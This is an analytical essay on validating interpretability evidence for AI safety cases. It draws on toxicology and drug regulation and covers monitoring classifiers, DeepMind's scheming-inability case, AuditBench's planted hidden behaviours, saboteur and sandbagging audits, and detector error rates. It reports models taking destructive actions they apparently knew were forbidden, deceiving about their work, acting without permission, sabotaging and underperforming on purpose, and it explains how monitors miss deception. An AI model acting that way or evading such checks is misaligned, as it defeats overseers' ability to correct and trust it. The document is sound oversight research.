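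Two months later Anthropic used interpretability to explain a problem that behavioural tests had already found, much as the EPA used gene data to explain the mouse tumours caused by p-dichlorobenzene. Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and internal analysis indicated that it was "aware that these actions are transgressive" at the time. If that is right, telling the model more clearly what is forbidden may not help much, because it already represents the action as forbidden. However, a representation of wrongdoing could be active without affecting what the model does next, so calling the model "aware" may overstate what the analysis showed.

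In its formal risk assessment for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, Anthropic reaches separate conclusions about chemical and biological risks and about autonomy. The biology section relies mainly on capability tests, such as designing RNA sequences. Analysis of the model's internals is less useful for assessing capabilities like these, except to check that the model is performing as well as it can.

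OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra also appears to have been based on the model's behaviour. The blogger Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which the company's head of safety systems said it withheld the model because it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and because it went ahead with tasks without asking for permission.

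### An alarm that can stop a training run

Internal signals affect decisions more directly in OpenAI's monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that classifiers read the model's activations at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any visible reasoning. Likely violations of critical security boundaries go to staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors.

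In this role the classifier only has to find events that deserve a closer look, much as omics profiling might do for crops. It doesn't have to prove anything about the model's goals. It will still need to be very precise. If it wrongly flagged one token in a million, a training run that produced ten billion tokens would cause 10,000 false alarms, which is far too many for people to check but perhaps not for automated investigators. A classifier that works as an alarm may also be much too weak to support the claim that a model never deceives anyone, because it could have missed deception when it flags nothing.

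### DeepMind's argument from inability

Google DeepMind took a different approach in its 2025 safety case on scheming for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scheming is when a model knowingly and secretly pursues a goal that its developer did not intend. The company argued that the model wasn't capable of doing severe harm this way, whatever its goals.

DeepMind argued that a model would need both stealth (the ability to get round oversight) at the level of the most skilled people and situational awareness (an understanding of itself and its deployment) to do severe harm by scheming. It also argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these, and so couldn't do such harm. It supported this second claim with five behavioural tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Because the argument is about ability, DeepMind didn't need to show what the model's internal goals were.

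*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people, each working about one day a week for three months. The reviewers praised the safety case for its clear structure and thoughtful tests, but could not establish whether DeepMind had used it in deciding to deploy the model or had written it only as research.

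They also found that the safety case left important terms undefined. DeepMind did not specify how much damage counted as "severe harm", or whether the case covered the model alone or also the tools and memory attached to it. "Internal deployment" could mean use by a few researchers or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. DeepMind also did not clearly explain when the case would stop being valid. This matters because the case relies on the model lacking certain abilities, and developers are working to improve some of them.

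The reviewers' strongest objection was to the first premise, which rests partly on the idea that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody was hiding anything. This is a good counterexample because an AI system could try to disguise deliberate damage as an ordinary mistake. Their other main example is weaker. Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a bad software release, which is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm.

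Some of the reviewers' complaints are about how well the case fits Assurance 2.0, a method that one reviewer helped develop. Readers who don't share the reviewers' preference for that method can give those complaints less weight. The problems with scope would remain under any method, and replacing the behavioural tests with interpretability evidence would not have solved them, because probing a model doesn't establish what "severe harm" means.

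Arguments that a model is unable to scheme will probably become harder to make as models improve. A developer whose model is capable of both stealth and situational awareness will have to argue that the model isn't disposed to scheme or that other safeguards would stop it. Internal evidence would be more useful for the first argument, though Barrett and colleagues say that directly proving alignment is the harder problem.

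### Safety cases before training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that AI cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues had criticised AI safety cases for concentrating on release, so OpenAI's attention to training is a step in the direction they wanted.

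The Chinese journalist 卜 describes OpenAI's guidelines in more detail in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The safety case should cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. A member of another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the training run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alarm in time.

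As 卜 describes the guidelines, developers should track whether a model changes its behaviour because it has recognised a test. After a serious incident, researchers should run experiments to find out how training produced the behaviour. Interpretability could help with both, but 卜 doesn't mention any required method for examining a model's internals, or a minimum accuracy for one.

OpenAI has since moved from proposing safety cases to using them. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, lists them among the company's new processes and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. The post emphasises monitorability, meaning how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Google DeepMind's safety team has also made written reasoning a priority. *A Summary of Recent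 Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) lists norms for it first among the team's highlights. Written reasoning is easier for a reviewer to follow than a set of activations, but its value depends on models continuing to write down the reasoning that matters.

### How common is mechanistic evidence?

Interpretability is still rare in the research literature on AI safety cases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies and sorted their evidence into seven types. About 42 studies explicitly used empirical evidence such as tests, eight used comparisons with people or other systems, and only six used mechanistic evidence, which explains a system's behaviour by its internal workings. A study can count under more than one type.

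Six may be too high for interpretability alone, because the mechanistic type also includes mathematical proofs about parts of a system. But Lee and colleagues collected the studies in August 2025, before the Sonnet 4.5 card came out, and excluded most informal publications, so their numbers reflect what researchers write about safety cases better than they reflect what AI companies do.

They also found that studies often did not define an acceptable level of risk or state how good the evidence had to be. At most 10% of them linked their claims to monitoring after deployment. So behavioural evidence lacks agreed standards too, even though it is far more common.

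### Who judges the evidence?

Company leaders make most of the decisions. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026). At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group may review decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) reports that under Anthropic's plan at the time, high-risk cases went to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. These bodies can ask for any evidence the company has, but unlike a toxicology committee, which has no product to sell, they are made up of people who work for or oversee the organisation that wants to release the model.

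Leaders may also approve a safety case without understanding it, especially if they are in a hurry or an AI system wrote the documents. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) suggests that decision-makers be required to show they can explain a safety case, challenge it and predict what would follow if parts of it changed. The paper includes tests for this, but they have not yet been tried on anyone. Such tests would be more useful when a safety case includes interpretability evidence, since few executives can judge a feature dictionary for themselves.

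Outside bodies have very different powers:

| Body | What it may demand | Power over a release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK AI Security Institute | Only what developers agree to share | None in law |
| European Commission, under the AI Act | Documents, information and access to the model, including source code | Can require safeguards, restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines |
| State of California, under its Transparency in Frontier AI Act | A published safety framework, reports on new models and notice of serious incidents | No approval before release; penalties for breaking the rules |
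| Outside auditors | Whatever a contract or law gives them | None directly |

The UK institute has done the most to develop the safety case format. It made safety cases a research topic in 2024, and its researchers have published several sketches and templates. The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. It could ask a developer for the data behind an interpretability claim, or inspect the model itself, but it would still have to decide which results are convincing.

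California's law requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but it doesn't require an audit of each model. OpenAI (2026) has published a framework explaining how its practices fit this law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers OpenAI's released models and, in some cases, internal models that might get around oversight. OpenAI's September guidelines would also give auditors enough access to check whether a safety case is valid, though the company can change these guidelines.

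None of these bodies appears to have published a standard for interpretability evidence, so a developer can't look up how accurate a deception probe must be, or how many laboratories must reproduce a circuit, before a reviewer will rely on either. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), which drew on a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, called for more precise and repeatable measurements of AI risk and for secure ways for third parties to check them. It set research priorities but did not create a test for methods to pass.

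AI companies may write the first standard themselves. Zvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary from December, describes a separate proposal to require developers to show that their safeguards work before making models more capable. OpenAI wants monitorability checked first but has not proposed a pass mark.

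## Would interpretability methods pass the validation tests?

Nobody appears to have put an interpretability method through a full validation study like the one behind the skin sensitisation tests, but researchers have tested several methods against individual criteria. The most useful results date from 2026. The researchers did not use the OECD's list, so applying toxicology's criteria to their results is an inference.

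### Would another analyst get the same answer?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), the network that researchers train to build a feature dictionary, starts from random numbers. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAEs trained on the same activations often produce different dictionaries when their starting numbers differ. In an SAE with 131,000 features, trained on one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features turned up again with different starting numbers. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model truly uses.

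Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the small model GPT-2, changing only the random seed. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a match. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of them. The two studies used different models and dictionary sizes, so this doesn't show that SAEs have improved. The matching rule was also fairly loose, since it allowed two features to point up to about 46 degrees apart.

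The average covers many features that reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group that reappeared in almost none. Removing the stable features damaged the language model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words.

A developer could therefore train several SAEs and cite only the features that recur. But unstable features activate less often than stable ones, and a feature for deception might also activate rarely, so filtering for stability could remove the feature that a safety case depends on.

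Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features together cover much the same region of activation space each time, even though the individual features differ. Gene data are somewhat similar, in that laboratories can disagree about many individual genes and still calculate similar doses.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) did not find this kind of agreement for circuits, which are maps of the components that produce a behaviour. The EU AI Act requires companies to document how a high-risk system works, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would file the same explanation. The model was again GPT-2, and the task was to finish sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Mahale varied seven choices an analyst must make, including how to search for the circuit and how to score it, using only options from published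 software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers produce the behaviour and how many components they use.

Two combinations picked at random gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, from 41% of combinations, was that a wide spread of components in the early layers was responsible. The second most common, from 28%, was that a few components in the late layers were responsible. Mahale proposes that a company should file such evidence only if one statement accounts for a large enough share of the combinations, which is 80% in the loosest version of the rule. The scoring metric was the most influential choice, but 59% of pairs still gave different statements when they used the same one.

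The 73% isn't the chance that two real experts would disagree, because the study counts every combination equally, while experts would probably cluster around a few popular settings. Circuits of the same size also agreed with each other more than random ones did, so they contain some information. The study is a single-author preprint about one small model and one task. But even the simplest statement, which had only two possible versions, differed in 40% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

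Results can also depend on the data. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature linked to refusal that researchers found in chat conversations but that did not carry over to ordinary web text.

Biologists who use AI models of DNA face a similar problem. According to *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, different methods can often give contradictory explanations, and most studies use a single method and report only isolated successes. This lets researchers report results selectively, just as a free choice among unfamiliar chemical tests would.

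None of these studies took the next step in the OECD's procedure, which is to give several outside laboratories the same protocol and the same coded samples.

### Searching for planted behaviours

The closest AI equivalent of a reference chemical is a model in which researchers have planted a hidden goal or behaviour for others to find.

Anthropic ran an early experiment of this kind in 2025. It secretly trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Three teams with access to the model's internals and training data worked out what it was doing, but a fourth team that could only talk to the model did not. The result suggests that access helps, but it can't show how much interpretability contributed, because those teams could also search the training data.

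Four teams are too few to compare tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent that can repeat the search as often as necessary. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include always flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and cheating on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into the code. The researchers planted each behaviour by training the model on either sample conversations or invented documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to admit to it.

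The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.

Success rates depended heavily on how the researchers had planted a behaviour. The average across tools was 51% for the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. It was 22% for the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours, so a developer could make a tool look more than twice as good by choosing easier test models.

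All 56 models also contained something hidden, so the success rates are a kind of sensitivity. The benchmark has no clean models on which to measure specificity. This gap is easier to fill than the shortage of harmless chemicals, because researchers can add models they haven't tampered with.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, did include benign models. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and added two benign versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts for each model, and a human auditor then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, giving each saboteur a probability of being one above 97% and each benign model a probability below 50%. The agent's own scores and summaries exposed only one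 of the three saboteurs.

That is encouraging, but by the method used earlier for small samples, three out of three gives a lower bound of only about 37% on sensitivity, and two out of two gives about 22% on specificity. The saboteurs also made no attempt to hide, and one of them stated its goal in its reasoning. The audit studied behaviour, not internals, so it is better evidence about the methods interpretability has to compete with than about interpretability itself.

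Planted cases may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that the narrow training used to plant a behavior changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas a tendency that develops over all of training could be more diffuse. But a natural fault might come out under simple questioning, because nobody deliberately trains an ordinary model to deny its faults. Toxicologists can compare their reference chemicals with some human data, but AI researchers have hardly any confirmed natural cases of hidden goals to compare with the planted ones.

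### Do internal methods beat asking the model?

SAEs may not be the best tool for detection. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary probes beat classifiers built on SAE features at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and it decided to put less work into SAEs. Probes are a fair comparator because they take much less compute to train.

AuditBench instead compares internal methods with better ways of questioning the model. The most successful tools used a second AI model to write many varied prompts. One tool gives the model being tested plain text to continue instead of a chat message, another has it write the user's side of the conversation, and a third supplies the first words of its answer.

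| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Plain text to continue, with varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| First words supplied, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| No extra tool | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from an automated behavioural audit | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Among the internal methods, SAEs helped little with any of the four groups of models. The best were a form of steering and "activation oracles", which are language models trained to describe activations in words. Each beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The five internal tools together raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on the models trained more strongly against confessing.

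An extra tool can make an investigation worse by giving the agent false leads. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent then looked for those faults. In other cases the tool found the right evidence but the agent didn't understand it. The SAE for the model that cheated on programming problems picked out features about the format of test inputs and outputs, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding.

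SAEs had one clear success, with a model in the easiest group that was quietly hostile to AI regulation. The agent identified this hostility in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. But it succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two questioning tools.

The questioning tools may lead partly because of how the researchers built the models. Continuing plain text works best on models that learned their behaviour from plain documents, where it succeeded over 80% of the time. On the hardest group of models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. The agent was also a fairly small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may use the raw evidence better.

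Internal methods have done better on other tasks. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a study in which comparing a model's activations before and after extra training identified the subject of that training more accurately than prompting did. They also mention an experiment in which investigators who could only question the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming. Questioning is not always better, but a developer who cites an internal method ought to show what it adds to good questioning.

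### Will the method work on the next model?

A validated chemical test normally stays valid for years because human skin doesn't change, but AI companies replace their models every few months. A new model's activations usually mean something different from the old one's, so the developer has to train a new probe or SAE. The old detector's measured accuracy doesn't carry over to the new one, and the most the developer could validate in advance is the procedure for building a detector.

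Little published research tests whether such a procedure still works on a model's successor. AuditBench gives some reason for concern, since tools that helped on one group of models failed on another even though both groups were versions of the same Llama model. A successor is likely to differ from its predecessor much more than those groups differed from each other.

The problem already affects how people read system cards. When Anthropic suppressed the representation related to recognising tests, deceptive behaviour reportedly rose more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models. This could mean that Opus 4.7 depended more on recognising tests, or only that the intervention worked better on it. To separate the two, Anthropic would need a way to measure how completely it had suppressed the representation in each model.

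One solution would be to plant a few known behaviours in a copy of every new model and check that the detector finds them. Laboratories do something similar when they run reference chemicals alongside new ones. The check would show whether the detector had stopped working altogether, but it would not prove that the detector finds deception that nobody planted.

### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive

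Lee and colleagues ask interpretability researchers to meet three scientific standards, each tied to a use. A claim is falsifiable if some test could prove it wrong, which matters when a developer wants to repair a fault at its source. It is reproducible if the same mechanism turns up across runs and under small changes, which matters when the output looks fine but the developer suspects bad reasoning behind it. It is predictive if researchers can use it to predict what the model will do in untried cases.

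Their main example is a translation model that has to choose a gender for "the doctor" in Spanish. Suppose researchers find a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form. If every doctor in their examples is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male". Only the first would suggest that the model is biased. To find out which is right, researchers have to test sentences for which the two explanations predict different results. Repeating the experiment on sentences like the original ones won't help, because both explanations fit those equally well.

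A probe for deception has the same problem, because it might instead detect a fictional setting that always appeared with lying in the training examples. Even a successful steering experiment doesn't show that the researchers have labeled the property correctly.

Lee and colleagues grade four families of methods:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
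| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models have to reason through concepts that experts chose beforehand. In one study, doctors corrected these concepts in a model that assessed knee arthritis from X-rays, and its performance improved significantly. But experts have to define the concepts again for each task. Attention maps show which words a model gives weight to. They do worst on the validation tests because they often describe what happened without making a claim that a test could refute.

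No method gets three clear passes. The grades are judgements rather than measurements, and "maybe" covers a wide range of cases. The low mark for SAEs on reproducibility fits the experiments with random seeds, but many features recur in nearly every run, so a flat "no" may be a little harsh. A safety committee would also want a number, because "reproducible" could mean that two analysts agree 80% or 99% of the time, and Lee and colleagues don't set a threshold.

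### The five tiers of TRUST

Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, propose a ladder of evidence called TRUST. The later tiers ask for progressively stronger independent evidence:

1. The model predicts well, the explanation matches what the model really does, and the information is useful to particular people for a particular task.
2. Independent experts can check the explanations without spending an unrealistic amount of time. Ideally they work blind, with some false explanations mixed in.
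3. Similar inputs produce similar explanations, and people from different professions understand them in the same way.
4. The method works on dozens of varied tasks, including artificial ones where researchers know the right answer.
5. Someone uses an explanation to choose a new experiment or intervention, carries it out, and gets the expected result.

The second tier overlaps with an argument in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) that people making high-stakes decisions can act on an explanation only if it fits the concepts they already use.

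The case study is iterative random forest, a method from biology. A random forest combines the predictions of a set of decision trees, for example about whether a stretch of DNA switches a gene on. The method grows the forest several times, each time giving more weight to the measurements that were useful earlier. It then finds measurements that repeatedly appear on the same path through a tree, which suggests that they act together. Finally, it repeats the analysis on resampled data and discards combinations that don't recur.

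Sanchez and Yu rate the method "robust" on the first, third and fifth tiers and "partial" on the other two. In a study of an inherited heart disease, biologists reviewed the suggested genes and gene pairs blind, alongside random ones. Laboratory experiments then confirmed four of the five suggestions tested. In fruit flies, 16 of the top 20 pairs matched previously reported interactions.

The heart study is better evidence because its experiments came after the prediction. The fruit fly result compares the method with existing findings, which is closer to tier 4. Four out of five is a small sample, and the one-sided lower bound on the success rate is about 34%. Still, a method whose predictions guide biologists' next experiments and mostly prove right has passed a harder test than most interpretability methods have faced.

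The other three methods do less well, and the two that explain language models' own decisions don't address the fifth tier. One of these two finds the circuit, or the parts of a model that matter, when the model grades prostate cancer from pathology reports. Urologists agreed that the words the method highlighted were relevant, but Sanchez and Yu object that such a circuit describes the flow of computation, not a medical reason.

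Yu helped develop all four methods, and the framework grew out of the work on random forests, so it isn't surprising that the random forest method scored highest. The low marks for some of her other work make the scoring more credible, though an outside team should repeat it. TRUST may also be hard to apply to deception. A biologist can test a suggested gene in the laboratory, but no experiment shows directly whether a model meant to deceive, so a fifth-tier test would have to predict behaviour that researchers can observe later.

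### When most alarms are false

As with tests for rare chemical harms, even an accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 conversations are deceptive, and a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%:

| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

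Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are right. A company that automatically cut off every flagged conversation would interrupt more than five honest ones for each deceptive one.

The detector is still useful if somebody checks the conversations it flags. A reviewer finds one deceptive case in every six or seven flagged conversations, compared with one in every 100 read at random. Treutlein and colleagues' auditor worked roughly this way. Average scores did not distinguish two of the saboteurs from the benign models, but the transcripts with the highest scores contained the evidence he needed.

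A second check can also help a lot. If another detector with the same accuracy examined the 585 flagged conversations, and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, it would flag 81 deceptive conversations and about 25 honest ones, so about 77% of its flags would be correct. Two probes trained on the same examples would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the second would help much less.

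The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence of safety than the table suggests. In the table, the share of deceptive conversations falls from 1% overall to about 0.1% among those without an alarm. But that assumes 90% sensitivity, which would normally be measured on known or planted deception. If the detector caught only 40% of natural cases, it would miss 60 of the 100 deceptive conversations, and about 0.6% of the conversations without an alarm would be deceptive. In a safety case, the absence of an alarm would then support a risk reduction of less than half.

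### Can interpretability catch a deceptive AI?

Some researchers hope that interpretability will eventually do much better than this. They argue that a sufficiently capable deceptive AI could say whatever its examiners want to hear, but that faking its internal processing would be much harder. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a well-known case for interpretability in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, but he did not claim that interpretability was the only way to make AI safe.

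Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, used to hold a similar view and now rejects it. Writing in a personal capacity, he agrees that behavioural tests have serious flaws, but thinks their critics often don't hold interpretability to the same standard. Models pack many concepts into the same units, and the tools for separating them add their own errors. These problems would prevent very confident conclusions even if the model weren't trying to hide anything. He doubts that either approach will give highly reliable protection against an AI far more capable than people, unless there is a major breakthrough.

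Nanda suggests defining high reliability, roughly, as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. To show with 95% confidence that a detector catches at least 99.9% of deceptive models, a developer would need to test it on about 3,000 of them without a miss, assuming they were a fair sample of the ones that matter. AuditBench has 56 models, with only 14 behaviours between them. Behavioural tests would need the same sample size, which supports Nanda's view that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing deserves special trust.

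He wants developers to combine many imperfect methods. They could read a model's written reasoning, set traps for it, and compare the answers of several copies that can't coordinate. Interpretability would add a signal that fails for different reasons. If a behavioural monitor misses 20% of deceptive cases and an internal one misses 30%, and the misses are unrelated, only 6% get past both. If the internal monitor misses everything the behavioural one misses, 20% still get through. How much interpretability adds therefore depends on how often the two monitors miss the same cases, and developers rarely publish that figure.

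AuditBench supports this approach only in part. Different tools found different behaviours, but a tool that helped with one behaviour could hinder with another. With chat alone, the agent spotted a model that defers to mistaken users in 17 of 64 attempts. With transcripts from the behavioural audit it succeeded in 41, but the transcripts made it worse at spotting a model with strong views on animal welfare. A portfolio therefore needs someone who can tell which results to believe. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from a partial understanding among the risks of relying on models' internals. A reviewer who sees a reassuring probe reading may well stop looking too soon.

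Nanda's position seems better supported than the stronger hope for now. He is less certain about the long run, because large numbers of AI researchers might find methods that people haven't thought of. Even a detector that works could lose its value if developers used it in training. A model under pressure to avoid setting off the detector may become honest, or it may learn to deceive without triggering it, and the detector's readings would look the same in both cases. A developer who wants to cite a detector as safety evidence therefore has good reason to keep it out of training and to test it again on each finished model.

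## Which regulatory procedures could be applied to interpretability evidence?

Most proposals to copy drug regulation for AI concern approving whole models. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) draws lessons from the FDA for overseeing large general-purpose models. *Certified Safe* (2024) recommends seriously considering an approval requirement for the most advanced models, after preparatory steps. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, warn that simply copying the FDA would suit frontier AI poorly, partly because the product is hard to define and nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the harms.

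Any approval system that uses interpretability results would need a way to decide which ones to believe, but fewer people have asked how a regulator should do this. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained in July 2026 that US officials had kept models off the market and then let them back, although "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release". Five procedures from chemical and drug regulation could help regulators judge the evidence, but none would settle how much risk is acceptable.

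### A written context of use

In 2008 the FDA could accept the seven kidney markers partly because the drug companies made only limited claims for them. An AI developer could limit an interpretability claim in the same way. For a probe, it would specify the model version, the kind of false statement detected, the setting and the decision that depends on the result, rather than claim broadly that the probe detects deception.

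Some AI researchers already argue for something similar. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) treats validity as a property of a particular interpretation and use of a result, so evidence for one use does not validate another. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, want each claim to specify what a model reliably does and in what context, in a form that an outside verifier can check on held-out examples. Under *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI agents in drug trials, evidence should match the intended use and the exact configuration validated. A rule like that would have helped the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case, who could not tell whether the case covered the tools and memory attached to the model.

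But a general-purpose model has too many uses for one statement to cover. The developer can describe its own coding agent, but not every product that other companies build on the model. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that the provider document capabilities and limitations, and that the deploying organisation show that the evidence applies to its own setting. Barrett and colleagues point out that frontier developers do not give customers a safety case for the model as a component, so deployers can't easily do their share yet. A developer could also define the context so narrowly that it excludes every hard case, but a reviewer could at least see what had been left out.

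### Reporting first, thresholds later

In 2001 biologists published MIAME, a list of the minimum information that a laboratory should report about a microarray experiment. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) cites it as a precedent for interpretability. The paper describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right, but their methods differed too much for a direct comparison.

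Their suggested checks would fit easily into a reporting form. A researcher who trains a probe would then change the activations experimentally to see whether the probe has found a cause or only a correlation. The researcher would also run the method on a random model, where it should find nothing, and report failures as well as favourable examples. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) says researchers should state the assumptions behind each causal claim, and includes an audit of ten papers. For tests of AI agents, *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) proposes publishing how much of each decision a reader can reconstruct from the records, including the weakest point, but sets no pass mark.

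A good reason to delay the pass mark is that a standards body needs detailed reports from many studies before it can tell which choices to standardise. In Mahale's circuit experiment, most of the variation in circuit size came from how the analyst disabled parts of the model and what replaced them. Yet fixing the method of disabling parts would have reduced the share of pairs of final statements that disagreed only from 73% to 70%. Fixing the scoring metric would have reduced it much more.

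Someone also has to check that a report's wording matches the evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared 186 claims in 50 papers with the strength of the methods behind them. AI models did most of the grading. A check of 43 claims against the original papers left 84% of their grades unchanged, so automated checking might help but would still need supervision.

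Better reporting of microarray experiments did not make omics data routine in regulation, so a reporting standard may not be enough to make interpretability evidence routine either. Lan and colleagues themselves warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. Developers could keep filing complete descriptions of methods that don't work, so a reporting standard for interpretability should probably include a date for reviewing the reports and deciding whether they support any thresholds.

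### Exploratory results without penalty

The FDA's 2005 scheme for voluntary submission of genomic data helped reviewers learn and led towards the first joint review of biomarkers with Europe. An AI version could let developers send unexplained features or odd probe readings to a public institute, which would not count them for or against a release. Lan and colleagues' proposed platform for negative and partial results comes closest to this, but it is meant for researchers and offers companies no protection from a regulator.

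The UK AI Security Institute would be a natural recipient of the data because it has no legal power to penalise anyone. The European Commission can impose fines, so it would have to promise not to base fines on the data. Either body could compare readings from several companies' models to learn what is normal, much as toxicologists use records of untreated rats.

A promise of no penalty could leave officials aware of a serious danger but unable to act on it, so they would need an exception for results that point to severe harm. A developer should also lose the protection if it cites favourable results from the same method in a safety case. Otherwise it could file only the unfavourable results as exploratory. The FDA similarly required companies to submit any genomic data they relied on.

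Developers may also have too little reason to join a voluntary scheme. Carpenter and Ezell note that drug companies want to stay on good terms with the FDA because they will need its approval for future products. The AI Now Institute (2024) cites the argument of Amy Kapczynski, an adviser to its project, that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. A body that cannot block a release lacks this leverage, so its scheme might mainly attract companies that already publish awkward findings.

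### Blind trials on the same models

Coded reference chemicals show whether a test works in laboratories that did not invent it. AI researchers have run smaller exercises of this kind. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes one by the UK AI Security Institute and two partners. One team trained five models, two of which hid some of their abilities during tests. A second team, which did not know which two, classified only one of the five correctly. After it was allowed to train the models further, it got two right, while coin tosses would have averaged two and a half. A probe correctly flagged one of the models that hid its abilities, but it also raised false alarms, and the team found its results hard to trust.

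The auditors won outright only if they also gave evidence that a referee could understand. A regulator could adopt the same rule, since an official may have to defend the conclusion in public.

Taylor and colleagues had only one auditing team and ten models, including those from a practice round, so they could not estimate error rates. A larger trial might give five teams the same protocol and the same 60 coded models, 30 clean and 30 altered. If a team cleared all 30 clean models, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its specificity would be about 90%. The other four teams would not raise that bound much, because they would judge the same models, but they would show whether the method depends on the analyst. If one team found 24 of the 30 altered models and another found 12, a regulator could not assume that the next company would do as well as the first team.

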